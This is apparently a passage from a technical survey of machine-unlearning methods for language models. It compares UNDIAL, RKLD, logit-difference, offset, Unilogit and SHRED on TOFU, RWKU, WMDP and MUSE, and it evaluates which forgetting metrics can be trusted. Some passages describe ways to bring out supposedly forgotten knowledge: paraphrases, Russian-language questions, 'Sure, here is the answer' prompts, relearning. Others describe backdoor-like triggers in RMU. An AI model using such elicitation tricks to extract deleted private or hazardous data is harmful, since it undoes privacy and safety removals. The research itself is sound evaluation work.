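UNDIAL did rather better on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 trials at making a model with about a billion weights forget 10% of the authors. They combined three scores, each from 0 to 1, for forgetting, general usefulness, and resemblance to the retrained model on tests of what a model was trained on. UNDIAL came third with 0.42 overall, behind SimNPO, a variant of NPO, with 0.53 and RMU with 0.52.

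UNDIAL's forgetting score was 0.27, close to the retrained model's 0.31, and its usefulness score was 0.78. NPO scored higher on forgetting, at 0.52, and preserved almost all of the model's usefulness, but it scored only 0.06 on the second measure because the model no longer resembled a retrained one. The ranking depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Without the second measure, a simple method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set ranked first.

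### One token in one context

Each UNDIAL target concerns the next token after a particular stretch of text. If the forget set contains "Anna Berg lives at 14 Mill Lane", UNDIAL lowers the logit of "14" after "Anna Berg lives at". The loss has no term for the token after "Anna Berg's home address is" or "The person who lives at 14 Mill Lane is". UNDIAL also doesn't lower the logit of "fourteen", and if "fourteen" was the second most likely token there, UNDIAL makes it more likely.

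The forgetting can still spread, because the same weights handle all of these sentences. Experiments so far have given conflicting results on how far it spreads. Dorna and colleagues tested on paraphrased questions, since TOFU otherwise reuses the questions from training, and UNDIAL's forgetting score was still close to the retrained model's. They also cite an experiment with other unlearned models in which paraphrasing the input raised scores on the supposedly forgotten material tenfold.

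A less favourable result comes from RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. It tests forgetting with fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and adversarial prompts, and also asks about related knowledge that the model should keep. Vasilev and colleagues ran UNDIAL on Llama 3.1 8B with no retain set:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge to forget | Related knowledge to keep | General factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
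| Original | 68.4 | 77.5 | 62.3 |
| UNDIAL, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 60.6 | 76.3 | 62.9 |
| UNDIAL, learning rate 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 58.7 | 75.5 | 62.7 |
| UNDIAL, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 56.9 | 73.2 | 59.8 |
| UNDIAL, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 57.2 | 65.5 | 48.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.3 | 74.0 | 62.8 |
| NPO | 19.3 | 60.0 | 63.2 |

Raising the learning rate fiftyfold barely increased forgetting but caused more and more damage elsewhere. Gradient ascent, stopped before it collapsed, caused far more forgetting and preserved more of the related knowledge than UNDIAL did at the highest learning rate. One plausible reason is that UNDIAL changed how the model continued the training sentences without changing much of its knowledge about the people. A γ too small for well-memorised facts could also have contributed.

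By contrast, UNDIAL did well on one task that closely matched its training. Vasilev and colleagues trained a model on listings from an online marketplace and asked it to complete a seller's item descriptions from their first half. For a seller with 387 items, UNDIAL with a retain loss lowered the overlap with the real text from 89.3 to 15.1, while the score on other sellers' listings fell only from 80.8 to 75.9. It was less successful for a seller with 1,065 items. The best run lowered the overlap from 48.9 to 39.2 and the score on other listings from 58.1 to 50.2.

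On the evidence so far, UNDIAL is a poor choice for removing everything a model knows about a person or subject. When the request is to remove facts, the forget set should state each fact in several wordings and in both directions, and the test questions should use wordings that are not in the forget set.

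## Other ways to build the output distribution used for forgetting

UNDIAL lowers the logit of one token, which shifts probability to the model's other predictions. This works badly when the next most likely token reveals the same knowledge. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example "Harry Potter's two best friends are". If the next word in the text is "Ron" and training makes it less likely, the model switches to "Hermione".

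Suppose the vocabulary held only "Ron", "Hermione" and the harmless "Tom", with logits of 4, 3 and 1. Softmax gives them 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. UNDIAL with γ = 3 changes the probabilities to 10.7%, 78.7% and 10.7%, so the model still answers with a character from the books.

Other logit-level methods try to find a distribution in which "Tom" has the highest probability. They differ mainly in where they get that distribution and in whether they train it into the weights or apply it each time the model generates a token.

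### Comparing the model with a copy that knows the text better

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books would predict. They had no such model, but they could easily make one that knew the books better, by fine-tuning a copy of Llama-2 7B on them. The tokens whose logits rise in the copy are probably the ones tied to the books, so the formula lowers those:

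$$z^{\text{generic}} = z - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(z^{\text{copy}} - z)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the correction doesn't change the logits of tokens whose logits fell. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. In the example, suppose the copy's logits are 5 for "Ron", 4 for "Hermione" and 0 for "Tom". The first two each rose by 1, so the corrected logits are −1, −2 and 1, and the probabilities are 11%, 4% and 84%. The procedure then fine-tunes the original model to predict the top token, "Tom", after the original text.

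The formula can also backfire. Suppose the copy has learned that "Hermione" comes next in this passage, which raises the logit for "Hermione" by 1 and lowers the logit for "Ron" by 0.5. The formula then lowers only the logit for "Hermione", and the probability of "Ron" rises to 95%.

The formula also does little when the original model is already nearly certain, because further training then barely changes the model's predictions. On its own, the formula had no effect on prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

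Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, with a generic replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Harry" became "Jon". They ran the original model on the altered text and used its logits in place of z in the formula. The model is much less likely to predict "Ron" once Harry is called Jon. They then trained the model to make these generic predictions on the unaltered text.

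GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 300 prompts by how much familiarity with the books each one showed. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 within 80 training steps, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 44.0% to 41.6%. The fine-tuning took about one hour of GPU time.

The model retained some knowledge, such as the insult "Mudblood", and still listed "Hogwarts" among famous fictional schools. A reply, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), is subtitled "Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows that questions in Russian easily brought out facts about the books after unlearning had seemed successful.

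### Reverse KL divergence

*RKLD* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the formula, drops the replacement of names and sets α to 8. Its method, reverse KL-divergence-based knowledge distillation (RKLD), trains the model towards the whole corrected distribution instead of its top token. In the example, the corrected logits are −4, −5 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.7%, 0.2% and 99.1%.

Because of the ReLU, this target can change even when both models' predictions stay the same. Adding the same number to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, but it can change which logits count as having risen. If the program compared log probabilities instead, the values for "Ron" and "Hermione" would each rise by only 0.03 in the example, and the formula would hardly lower them.

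RKLD's main change is in how it measures the distance between the target distribution q and the model's distribution p. KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two versions:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

UNDIAL's cross-entropy amounts to forward KL, which weights each token by its probability in the target, so it mainly penalises a model for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely in the target. Reverse KL weights each token by the model's own probability, so it mainly penalises a model for keeping probability on tokens that have almost no probability in the target.

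Suppose training has brought the model to 25% for "Ron", 5% for "Hermione" and 70% for "Tom". Measured against RKLD's target, the forward KL is 0.31 and the reverse KL is 0.81. Reverse KL also gives the stronger gradient pushing down Ron's logit, at 0.70 against 0.24. At the start of training, forward KL gives the stronger gradient, at 0.70 against 0.20. Reverse KL is thus most useful for removing what remains of a leak.

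The weakness of reverse KL is that it penalizes a loss of variety only lightly. If the target probabilities were 1%, 49.5% and 49.5%, a model that gave 1%, 1% and 98% would have a forward KL of 1.59 but a reverse KL of only 0.63. For unlearning, losing one acceptable alternative usually matters less than revealing the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on TOFU using its forget quality score, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. A value above 0.05 means the test detects no significant difference between them. When 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, reverse KL scored 0.52 and forward KL about 0.00000001. The answers to be forgotten still had an average probability of 0.26 with forward KL, compared with 0.04 with reverse KL.

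These scores come from the training epoch with the best forget quality, which a developer could not identify without a retrained model. RKLD also did badly when Vasilev and colleagues ran it on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. The model's score on the knowledge to be forgotten fell from 68.4 to 28.1, but its scores also fell from 77.5 to 33.4 on related knowledge and from 62.3 to 13.9 on general factual questions.

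### Subtracting an assistant's logits

RKLD's corrected distribution makes a poor model if one uses it directly to answer questions. Wang and colleagues found that it scored badly on rephrased questions and lowered the model's general usefulness. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, designed a correction that works during generation. They train a small assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtract its logits from the main model's:

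$$z^{\text{unlearned}} = z - \alpha\,z^{\text{assistant}}$$

If the assistant also predicted ordinary grammar, subtracting its logits would damage the main model's grammar. Ji and colleagues therefore train the assistant to give every token the same probability on retain-set text. Subtracting equal logits changes nothing after softmax, so the main model's predictions on that text stay the same. On the forget set, the assistant might have logits of 5, 3 and 0 for "Ron", "Hermione" and "Tom". With α at 1, subtracting these from the main model's logits gives −1, 0 and 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%.

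Both parts of the assistant's training have natural end points, unlike gradient ascent. The assistant also only has to lack the knowledge the main model should keep, which is easier than learning all of it.

For Llama-2 7B, Ji and colleagues build the assistant from the first 8 of the model's 32 layers and its output matrix. They freeze those weights and train only small added matrices with about 20 million weights. When forgetting 10% of TOFU, their method reached a forget quality of 0.48 and left the model's usefulness score at 0.62, while the best version of NPO reached 0.29 and lowered usefulness to 0.53. Their method still did some damage, as the overlap between the model's answers about the retained authors and the correct answers fell from 98.2 to 85.9.

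Removing paraphrases of the forget set from the training data lowered forget quality from about 0.5 to below 0.000001. An assistant trained on only one wording of a fact gives little to subtract when the question uses another. Adding the same extra data to the other methods made their results worse.

### Applying the difference between two small models

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, address the case in which a developer can read a large model's logits but not change its weights. They start with two identical small models, freeze one and train the other. The difference between their logits corrects the large model:

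$$z^{\text{unlearned}} = z + \alpha\,(z^{\text{trained}} - z^{\text{frozen}})$$

In terms of probabilities, this takes the ratio of the trained small model's probability for each token to the frozen small model's, raises it to the power α, multiplies the large model's probability by the result, and rescales the products to sum to 1. Training applies a standard unlearning loss, such as gradient ascent, to this combined prediction but updates only the trained small model.

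Suppose the frozen small model has logits of 3, 2 and 1 for the three tokens, and training changes them to −1, −1 and 1. The differences are −4, −3 and 0, so with α at 1 the large model's logits become 0, 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 21%, 21% and 58%. With α at 0.2, the probabilities are 64%, 29% and 7%, and "Ron" is again the most likely token.

Huang and colleagues saw the same effect on TOFU. With α at 0.2, the combined model correctly gave an invented author's genre as geology, a fact it was supposed to have forgotten. With α at 1, it gave a fluent wrong answer, and with α at 5, it produced gibberish.

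One test of offset unlearning used two 7-billion-weight models to correct a 13-billion-weight model, and compared this with training the larger model directly. When both approaches used gradient ascent and forgot similar amounts, the correction preserved more knowledge of real authors (75.0 against 52.3) but less about the invented authors that the model should have remembered (41.0 against 51.2). Both scores for invented authors are far below the original model's 96.3. Ji and colleagues also tested offset unlearning when forgetting 10% of TOFU, and their best version had a forget quality of only 0.00004.

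*UCD* (2025) and *Divergence Decoding* (2026) get the difference another way, by training one small model with the forget set and one without it. If these two auxiliary models were as large as the main model, and trained on the same data as the original and retrained models, the formula with α at 1 would give exactly the retrained model's predictions. This would have no practical use, because the developer would already have the retrained model.

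*UCD* also proves that small models can be enough if the differences between their logits match those between the large models up to a constant factor. This assumption is plausible for common words, but less plausible for an obscure fact that a large model memorises and a small one does not.

### Correction in the weights or at generation

| Method | Extra model to train | Models needed after unlearning | Main model's weights |
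|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | None | Main model | Changed |
| *Who's Harry Potter?* and RKLD | Full-size copy that learns the forget set | Main model | Changed |
| Logit difference | Small assistant that learns the forget set | Main model and assistant | Unchanged |
| Offset unlearning | Small model that learns to forget | Main model and two small models | Unchanged |

Methods that correct the logits during generation add computation to every answer. The assistant model used by Ji and colleagues has about 1.3 billion weights and increases the computation per token by roughly a fifth. The two small models used by Huang and colleagues more than double it, although the extra computation would matter less with a much larger main model.

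An assistant model that has memorised the forget set could also leak it, as Dong and colleagues point out. The risk may be greater than with the original model, which learned the private text among billions of other documents, whereas the assistant has learned little else. A developer using RKLD can delete the further-trained copy once distillation ends, but logit difference requires the assistant for as long as the service runs. A company using logit difference to honour a deletion request would therefore have to keep a second model trained on the data it had promised to delete.

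Offset unlearning avoids this because it trains one of its two small models to forget. Comparing the two could still help an attacker find the forgotten subjects, since their outputs should differ most on those.

Correcting the output during generation gives no protection once the main model's weights are public, because auxiliary models leave those weights unchanged, as the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes. If the correction is trained into the weights, an attacker at least has to get around it, though the Russian questions about Harry Potter show that this may be easy.

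Leaving the weights unchanged can be an advantage when a company serves the model through an interface, because the company can withdraw a faulty correction immediately or switch it off for approved researchers.

UNDIAL produced better text in one direct comparison. Dong and colleagues trained an auxiliary model to memorise the forget set and used it to correct GPT-Neo 125M during generation. This lowered extraction likelihood to 0.017, close to UNDIAL's 0.019 with γ at 10, but the MAUVE score for text quality was 0.172, compared with 0.450 for UNDIAL. The result may not apply to logit difference, because its assistant model learns to give flat predictions outside the forget set.

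### Replacing the fixed subtraction

Several later methods keep UNDIAL's self-distillation but change the target. Unilogit, the method of Vasilev and colleagues, removes the setting γ. It gives the true token k whatever logit makes its probability 1/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary:

$$z_k^{\text{adjusted}} = \log\frac{\sum_{i\neq k} e^{z_i}}{|V|-1}$$

With Llama 2's 32,000-token vocabulary, the target probability is 0.003%, no matter how certain the model was. This fixes UNDIAL's weak effect on strongly memorised tokens. However, it does not suppress the runner-up, so "Hermione" would get about 88% in the example.

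Unilogit also uses reverse KL and recomputes the target from the current model at each step. This makes it much closer to gradient ascent than it looks. Because the target always keeps the other tokens in their current proportions, the forget loss depends only on the true token's probability p. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$p\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log(|V|-1)\right)$$

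With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this factor is 11.3 when p is 0.9, 0.06 when p is 0.01, and zero when p is 1/|V|. So Unilogit is gradient ascent with a weight on each token that shrinks to zero as p falls to 1/|V|. Unlike UNDIAL's fixed target, its forget loss does nothing to keep the other tokens' probabilities in their original proportions.

Unilogit seems to work better than UNDIAL. On RWKU, when both methods scored about 66 on related knowledge, Unilogit lowered the score on the knowledge to be forgotten to 20.4, while UNDIAL left it at 57.2. Unilogit also kept its score on general factual questions at 63.3, compared with 48.5 for UNDIAL. When the task was to forget an online seller with 1,065 items, Unilogit forgot more than UNDIAL and preserved more of the other sellers' listings.

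Vasilev and colleagues describe Unilogit as robust to its settings, but raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ on RWKU cut the score for related knowledge from 65.7 to 43.2. They also note that gradient ascent came close to Unilogit on this benchmark, which is consistent with the formula above.

*DUET* (2026) prompts a model to refuse, then trains the unlearned model to match the prompted model's largest logits without the prompt. Training needs only the questions that bring out the unwanted knowledge, not their answers. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) reports better results than DUET from a method that also matches the sizes of the logits. Replacing its loss with one that compares only the logits' relative ranking raised the success rate of attacks from 12.5% to 23.5%.

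### Lowering only the surprising tokens

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) corrects only the half of the positions where the original model gives the true token the lowest probability. These tend to include names, dates and unusual events, which are often the least predictable tokens in a passage even after a model has memorised it. At the other positions, the target is the original distribution, so the forget set also serves as a retain set. Focused UNDIAL had already limited training to nouns and names, but SHRED needs no parser and can also select a password or a rare verb.

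The program skips the start of each passage, where tokens are hard to predict simply because there is little context. At the positions it corrects, it removes the true token from the target, which gives 0%, 88% and 12% in the example. A stronger version also removes the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. "Ron" and "Hermione" together have 96%, so only "Tom" remains. This version solves the runner-up problem without an auxiliary model, but at other positions it could remove every sensible continuation.

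Hu and colleagues varied the share of corrected positions from 10% to 100% on TOFU. Correcting 50% to 75% gave the best balance of forgetting and usefulness, and correcting all of them was consistently worse. They describe the 100% setting as essentially UNDIAL, though the match is approximate because UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount from the token's logit, while SHRED removes the token. The result still supports the idea that lowering the probability of commas and common words harms the model unnecessarily.

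On the MUSE news articles, SHRED reduced verbatim recall from 0.584 to 0.202 without a retain set, close to the retrained model's 0.208. It still damaged performance on retained articles, where the score fell from 0.552 to 0.389. Training SHRED with LoRA to save memory lowered usefulness on TOFU by about 8 points compared with updating all the weights.

When the tokeniser splits a name into pieces, the later pieces are usually easy to predict, so SHRED's selection rule is likely to leave them out of the correction. SHRED would then train the model to keep completing the name when given its beginning.

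SHRED lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP by only 3 to 5 points unless the settings were aggressive enough to ruin MMLU performance. Hu and colleagues suggest that the forget set doesn't contain most of the knowledge the questions test. Keywords from the correct answers appeared in the cybersecurity forget set for only 46% of questions, compared with 93% in biology. They read five of the cybersecurity matches and found that only one involved shared knowledge. In another, the word "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a document about attacks on phone memory.

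Five matches are too few for a reliable estimate, but the mismatch helps explain why RMU does so much better on this test, since RMU depends much less on the forget set containing each fact.

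## Measuring forgetting and checking for damage to other abilities

The gap between RMU and SHRED on WMDP depends partly on which facts the questions test. Other checks on a finished run also miss some problems, so a developer needs to use several.

### Multiple-choice scores

On a four-option test, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scores 31.2% on WMDP biology, which corresponds to knowing about 8% of the answers, down from 52% before. The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but a model that could rule out two wrong options on every question would average 50% without being sure of any answer.

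A score of 25% does not show that the forgetting was selective. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.5% to 24.7%, but also lowered its MMLU score from 60.8% to 24.3%. Both scores fell to about the level of random guessing, so the model had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject.

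A score below 25% also doesn't mean extra forgetting, because a damaged model may answer every question with the same letter. If A is the right answer to 22% of the questions, a model that always answers A scores 22%, whatever it knows. Counting how often the model picks each letter reveals this problem. Repeating the test with the options rotated through all four positions corrects it, because a model that always picks the same letter then averages exactly 25%.

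A score that stays well below 25% after rotation is more worrying, because a model can only avoid the right option more often than chance if it has some information about which option is right. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, one unlearned model scored 16.6% on biology questions, which is low enough to warrant the rotation check.

### Written answers and extraction

A model that fails to pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question may still write out the answer when asked an open question. The usual way to score written answers is ROUGE, which measures how many words they share with the correct answer. A wrong answer can therefore score high. If the correct answer is "Anna Berg's father worked as a florist" and the model writes "surgeon" instead of "florist", six of the seven words still match. A refusal or gibberish scores close to zero, even if the model still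 holds the fact.

Dorna and colleagues therefore also score the model's answers to paraphrased questions and to prompts ending in "Sure, here is the answer:". These tests catch some shallow forgetting, but a low score shows only that those wordings failed to elicit the information.

Extraction metrics compare the model's predictions with a known text token by token. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens predicted correctly, which Dong and colleagues also measured for UNDIAL. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs in order to complete the rest exactly:

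$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens that is enough. Suppose a model predicts every token of a twenty-token answer correctly except the eighteenth. Its exact memorisation is 19/20, or 0.95. But it cannot complete the answer exactly until someone supplies the first eighteen tokens, so its extraction strength is only 0.10. If the secret is the fifth token, the low extraction strength is misleading, because the model still predicts the secret.

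The truth ratio avoids the need for an exact match by comparing a paraphrase of the correct answer with a similar but false one:

$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{false}}}$$

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.008 and a false answer 0.002, the ratio of the correct answer's probability to their sum is 0.8. Unlearning might divide both probabilities by a hundred, which would make the model very unlikely to write the correct answer, but the ratio would stay at 0.8 because the correct answer would still be four times as likely as the false one. The TOFU benchmark originally used a different version of this ratio. The result depends on the false answer chosen, since a model may give the true answer a higher probability merely because it sounds more plausible.

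### Comparing with a retrained model

TOFU's forget quality score is a p-value, so it depends heavily on the number of questions. Wang and colleagues report scores for Phi-1.5B before any unlearning. The score was 0.003 with 1% of the authors in the forget set (40 questions) and about 3 × 10⁻¹³ with 5% (200 questions). The model had trained on all the authors in both cases, but the larger test had more statistical power. A score above 0.05 on a small forget set may mean only that there were too few questions to detect what the model still knew.

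Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a model was trained on a text, usually by comparing how well it predicts that text with how well it predicts similar text it has never seen. After ideal unlearning, the attacks should do no better than chance. They can also detect too much forgetting, since the forget set stands out just as clearly when the model predicts it far worse than unseen text.

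The attack needs unseen text of exactly the same kind. Dorna and colleagues could generate more invented authors with the prompts that produced the first ones, but a company handling a real deletion request usually has neither matching text nor a retrained model. The researchers therefore used these scores only to judge the finished models, not to choose settings.

### Testing the metrics themselves

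To find out which metrics are reliable, Dorna and colleagues tested twelve of them on versions of Llama-3.2-1B whose training they controlled. Thirty models had learned the facts about the TOFU authors that were to be forgotten, some from the original questions and others from paraphrases or biographies. Another thirty had not learned these facts, but some had trained on the same questions with false answers, or on biographies of real celebrities, so that a metric could not separate the two groups by format alone. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen model from the first group a higher score than one from the second, so a metric that is no better than chance would get 0.5.

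They then took about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods and excluded those that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness or that the metric being tested did not rate as unlearned. They rounded the remaining models' weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. Rounding adds no knowledge, so they marked a metric down if its score for remaining knowledge rose afterwards. In another test, they trained the models on the forget set for one epoch and marked a metric down if its score rose faster for the unlearned models than for a retrained model given the same training.

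| Metric | Faithfulness | After rounding | After relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

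ROUGE, which many unlearning papers rely on, ranks about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. Membership inference separates the two groups of models very well, but rounding the weights can reverse its result.

The relearning column is harder to interpret. If a model still holds a fact but never outputs it, a metric based only on outputs will correctly show that the outputs lack the fact, but will be penalized when the model quickly relearns it. The column thus measures how well a metric detects hidden knowledge, which is difficult for any metric based on outputs.

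Extraction strength is still the best single choice when the forget set contains the exact text to be forgotten. It helps little when the goal is to make a model forget how to build a weapon, because there is no single text for the model to complete. Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics on only one benchmark and one small model, and they acknowledge that the findings need checking on other benchmarks and models.

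### RMU and UNDIAL under one protocol

The same researchers' comparison of unlearning methods on TOFU, in which UNDIAL came third, also used Llama-3.2-1B. Their forgetting score combines four metrics, the first four in the table above, each subtracted from 1. Resemblance to the retrained model comes from four membership inference attacks. The overall scores are harmonic means, which stay low if any part is low:

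| Model | Forgetting | Resemblance to retrained model | Usefulness | Overall | Overall without resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

(The 0.47 in the top row follows from the two scores beside it. The paper prints 0.58 there, which is the value with all three parts.)

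RMU beats UNDIAL under both formulas, but the formulas are questionable. Both keep rewarding more forgetting, even beyond the retrained model's forgetting score of only 0.31. When the resemblance score is left out, RMU and gradient ascent both beat the retrained model they are supposed to imitate. UNDIAL's forgetting score is closer to the retrained model's than RMU's is, and the two methods' resemblance scores are almost equal.

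RMU's low usefulness score is also hard to interpret, because half of it is the fluency of the model's answers to questions about the forgotten authors. RMU tends to make the model produce gibberish on those questions, so the score could fall a long way even if the model's other abilities were intact.

Dorna and colleagues ran 27 trials for each method. For UNDIAL, they varied the learning rate, the amount subtracted from the logit and the weight of the retain loss. For RMU, they varied the learning rate, the steering coefficient and the layer, choosing among layers 6, 11 and 16 of a 16-layer model. Their RMU formula weights the forget and retain losses equally, whereas Li and colleagues weighted the retain loss by 350 to 1,600. Tuning that weight might have reduced RMU's damage to the model's usefulness.

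The comparison by Wang and colleagues includes RMU but not UNDIAL. Their own method, UUE, inserts a small matrix after the feed-forward part of several middle layers. The change depends only on components of the activation that are close to zero on retain-set text, so activations on that text stay almost the same. When LLaMA-2 7B was made to forget 5% of TOFU, the overlap between its answers about the forgotten authors and the correct answers was 0.77 after RMU and 0.48 after UUE. The original model scored 0.97 and the retrained one 0.40. So RMU produced too little forgetting here, whereas in the test by Dorna and colleagues it produced more than retraining did. RMU's results on TOFU evidently depend a great deal on the model and settings.

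On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the average WMDP score from 54.5% to 35.6%, and UUE lowered it to 35.4%. UUE preserved more knowledge of neighbouring MMLU subjects, on which the model scored 48.7% after UUE and 42.4% after RMU.

Some of the other figures look unreliable. The original Llama-3-8B is listed at 47.2% for biology and 70.8% for cybersecurity, but Dang and colleagues measured 71.2% for biology, so the two columns were probably swapped. For Yi-34B after RMU, the cybersecurity and MMLU scores match those Li and colleagues published, but the biology score is 51.2% instead of their 30.7%. If 30.7% is correct, RMU lowered the biology score much further than UUE, which left it at 45.2%.

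### Losing neighbouring knowledge

Li and colleagues found that RMU destroyed much of the model's knowledge of virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to the forget sets. Such losses can be almost invisible in the overall MMLU score. If scores on two of the 57 subjects each fell by 30 points and the rest stayed the same, the average over subjects would fall by only 1.05 points, about as much as the overall score fell in their experiments.

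Wang and colleagues focused their MMLU test on subjects similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by 18 points, from 60.8% to 42.4%, although their version of RMU removed less hazardous knowledge than the original. On the much smaller Phi-1.5B, RMU lowered the MMLU score by only 2.9 points, but the WMDP biology score also fell only from 53.3% to 45.7%.

Adding more tests of general ability doesn't help much to detect damage. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports eight such tests for Zephyr-7B, covering common sense, science, toxic language and other topics, and RMU changed every score by less than one point. A developer should instead list the harmless subjects closest to the forget set, such as vaccine research or network administration, and report results for each one separately.

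### A forget-set word in a harmless question

The same paper examines a kind of damage that normal MMLU questions don't reveal. It replaces one wrong option in each question with a name for the Covid virus, a term common in the biology forget set. For example, in a question about the effects of pressure on the facial nerve, the virus's name replaces one of the three wrong effects. This should make the question slightly easier, since the new option is obviously wrong. The original Zephyr-7B's score rose from 58.4% to 59.8%, but the RMU model's score fell from 56.8% to 47.3%.

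Other methods did worse, with Adaptive RMU scoring 43.3% and one of the two NPO versions scoring 29.4%. Increasing the steering coefficient c made the RMU model more vulnerable, which is another reason not to set it higher than forgetting requires. Longer phrases from the forget set did more damage. The RMU model scored 52.7% with two-word phrases and 41.8% with sixteen-word phrases. Phrases closest in meaning to their source documents were the most harmful.

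The paper compares this with a backdoor attack, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that a hidden trigger in the input produces an output the attacker chose. In RMU, the trigger is a forget-set word and the output is the target vector. The forget loss trains the model to produce this vector on every token of a hazardous document, and words typical of such documents are an easy cue for producing it. When one of these words appears in an anatomy question, the attention layers can carry its effect to later tokens.

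On this view, the retain loss is the defence, and the paper strengthens it with random noise. For each retain-set text, the program draws a vector δ from a normal distribution with variance ν and adds it to the frozen model's activations at layer 7. The updated model then trains towards these noisy activations. The method, Random Noise Augmentation, needs no extra pass through the model. These are the results on Zephyr-7B:

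| Zephyr-7B | WMDP average | MMLU | MMLU with a forget-set word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| RMU with noise | 29.8 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Adaptive RMU with noise | 30.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 |

On the altered questions, the noise recovered 5 of the 12.5 points that RMU had lost relative to the original model, and 13.3 of the 16.5 points that Adaptive RMU had lost. But it did not help RMU when the questions contained phrases instead of a single word. With two-word phrases, the score was 52.1% with noise and 52.7% without. With eight-word phrases, it was 42.8% with noise and 44.6% without. The noise also makes an unlearned model relearn the forgotten material faster.

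The theory behind the remedy is less convincing than the results for Adaptive RMU. It assumes that a forget-set word disturbs the activations by random noise centred on zero. That sits badly with the backdoor comparison, in which the word should push activations in one particular direction, towards the target vector. From this assumption the paper derives the probability that the noise-trained model resists the word:

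$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1 + r}\right)$$

Here η is the variance of the disturbance, and r compares how sensitive the loss is to the activation with and without the word. If η equals ν and r is 1, the probability is 0.35. The paper describes resistance as holding "with high probability", but the formula's value cannot exceed one half.

Nor does the noise change what the retain loss asks for. If d is the number of entries in the activation, averaging over δ gives

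$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{updated}} - (h_{\text{frozen}} + \delta)\rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\text{updated}} - h_{\text{frozen}}\rVert^2 + d\nu$$

The last term is constant, so the loss is still lowest when the activations stay where they were. The noise only makes individual training steps more erratic, which may stop the model from relying too much on a few telltale words. Two standard ways of preventing overfitting had a similar but weaker effect on RMU. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, raised the score on the altered questions to 49.7%, and dropout, which randomly sets some entries to zero, raised it to 49.4%.

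Anyone trying the method with RMU should check whether the code treats ν, for which the best value was 0.03, as a variance or a standard deviation. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, the noise vector has a length of about 11 if ν is the variance, which is longer than the target vector's 6.5, and about 1.9 if ν is the standard deviation.

The test is worth running whether or not the remedy is used. It requires only a list of typical forget-set terms and an existing set of harmless questions. The original model must also answer the altered questions, because its score on them is the right baseline.

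### Answers that reveal what was unlearned

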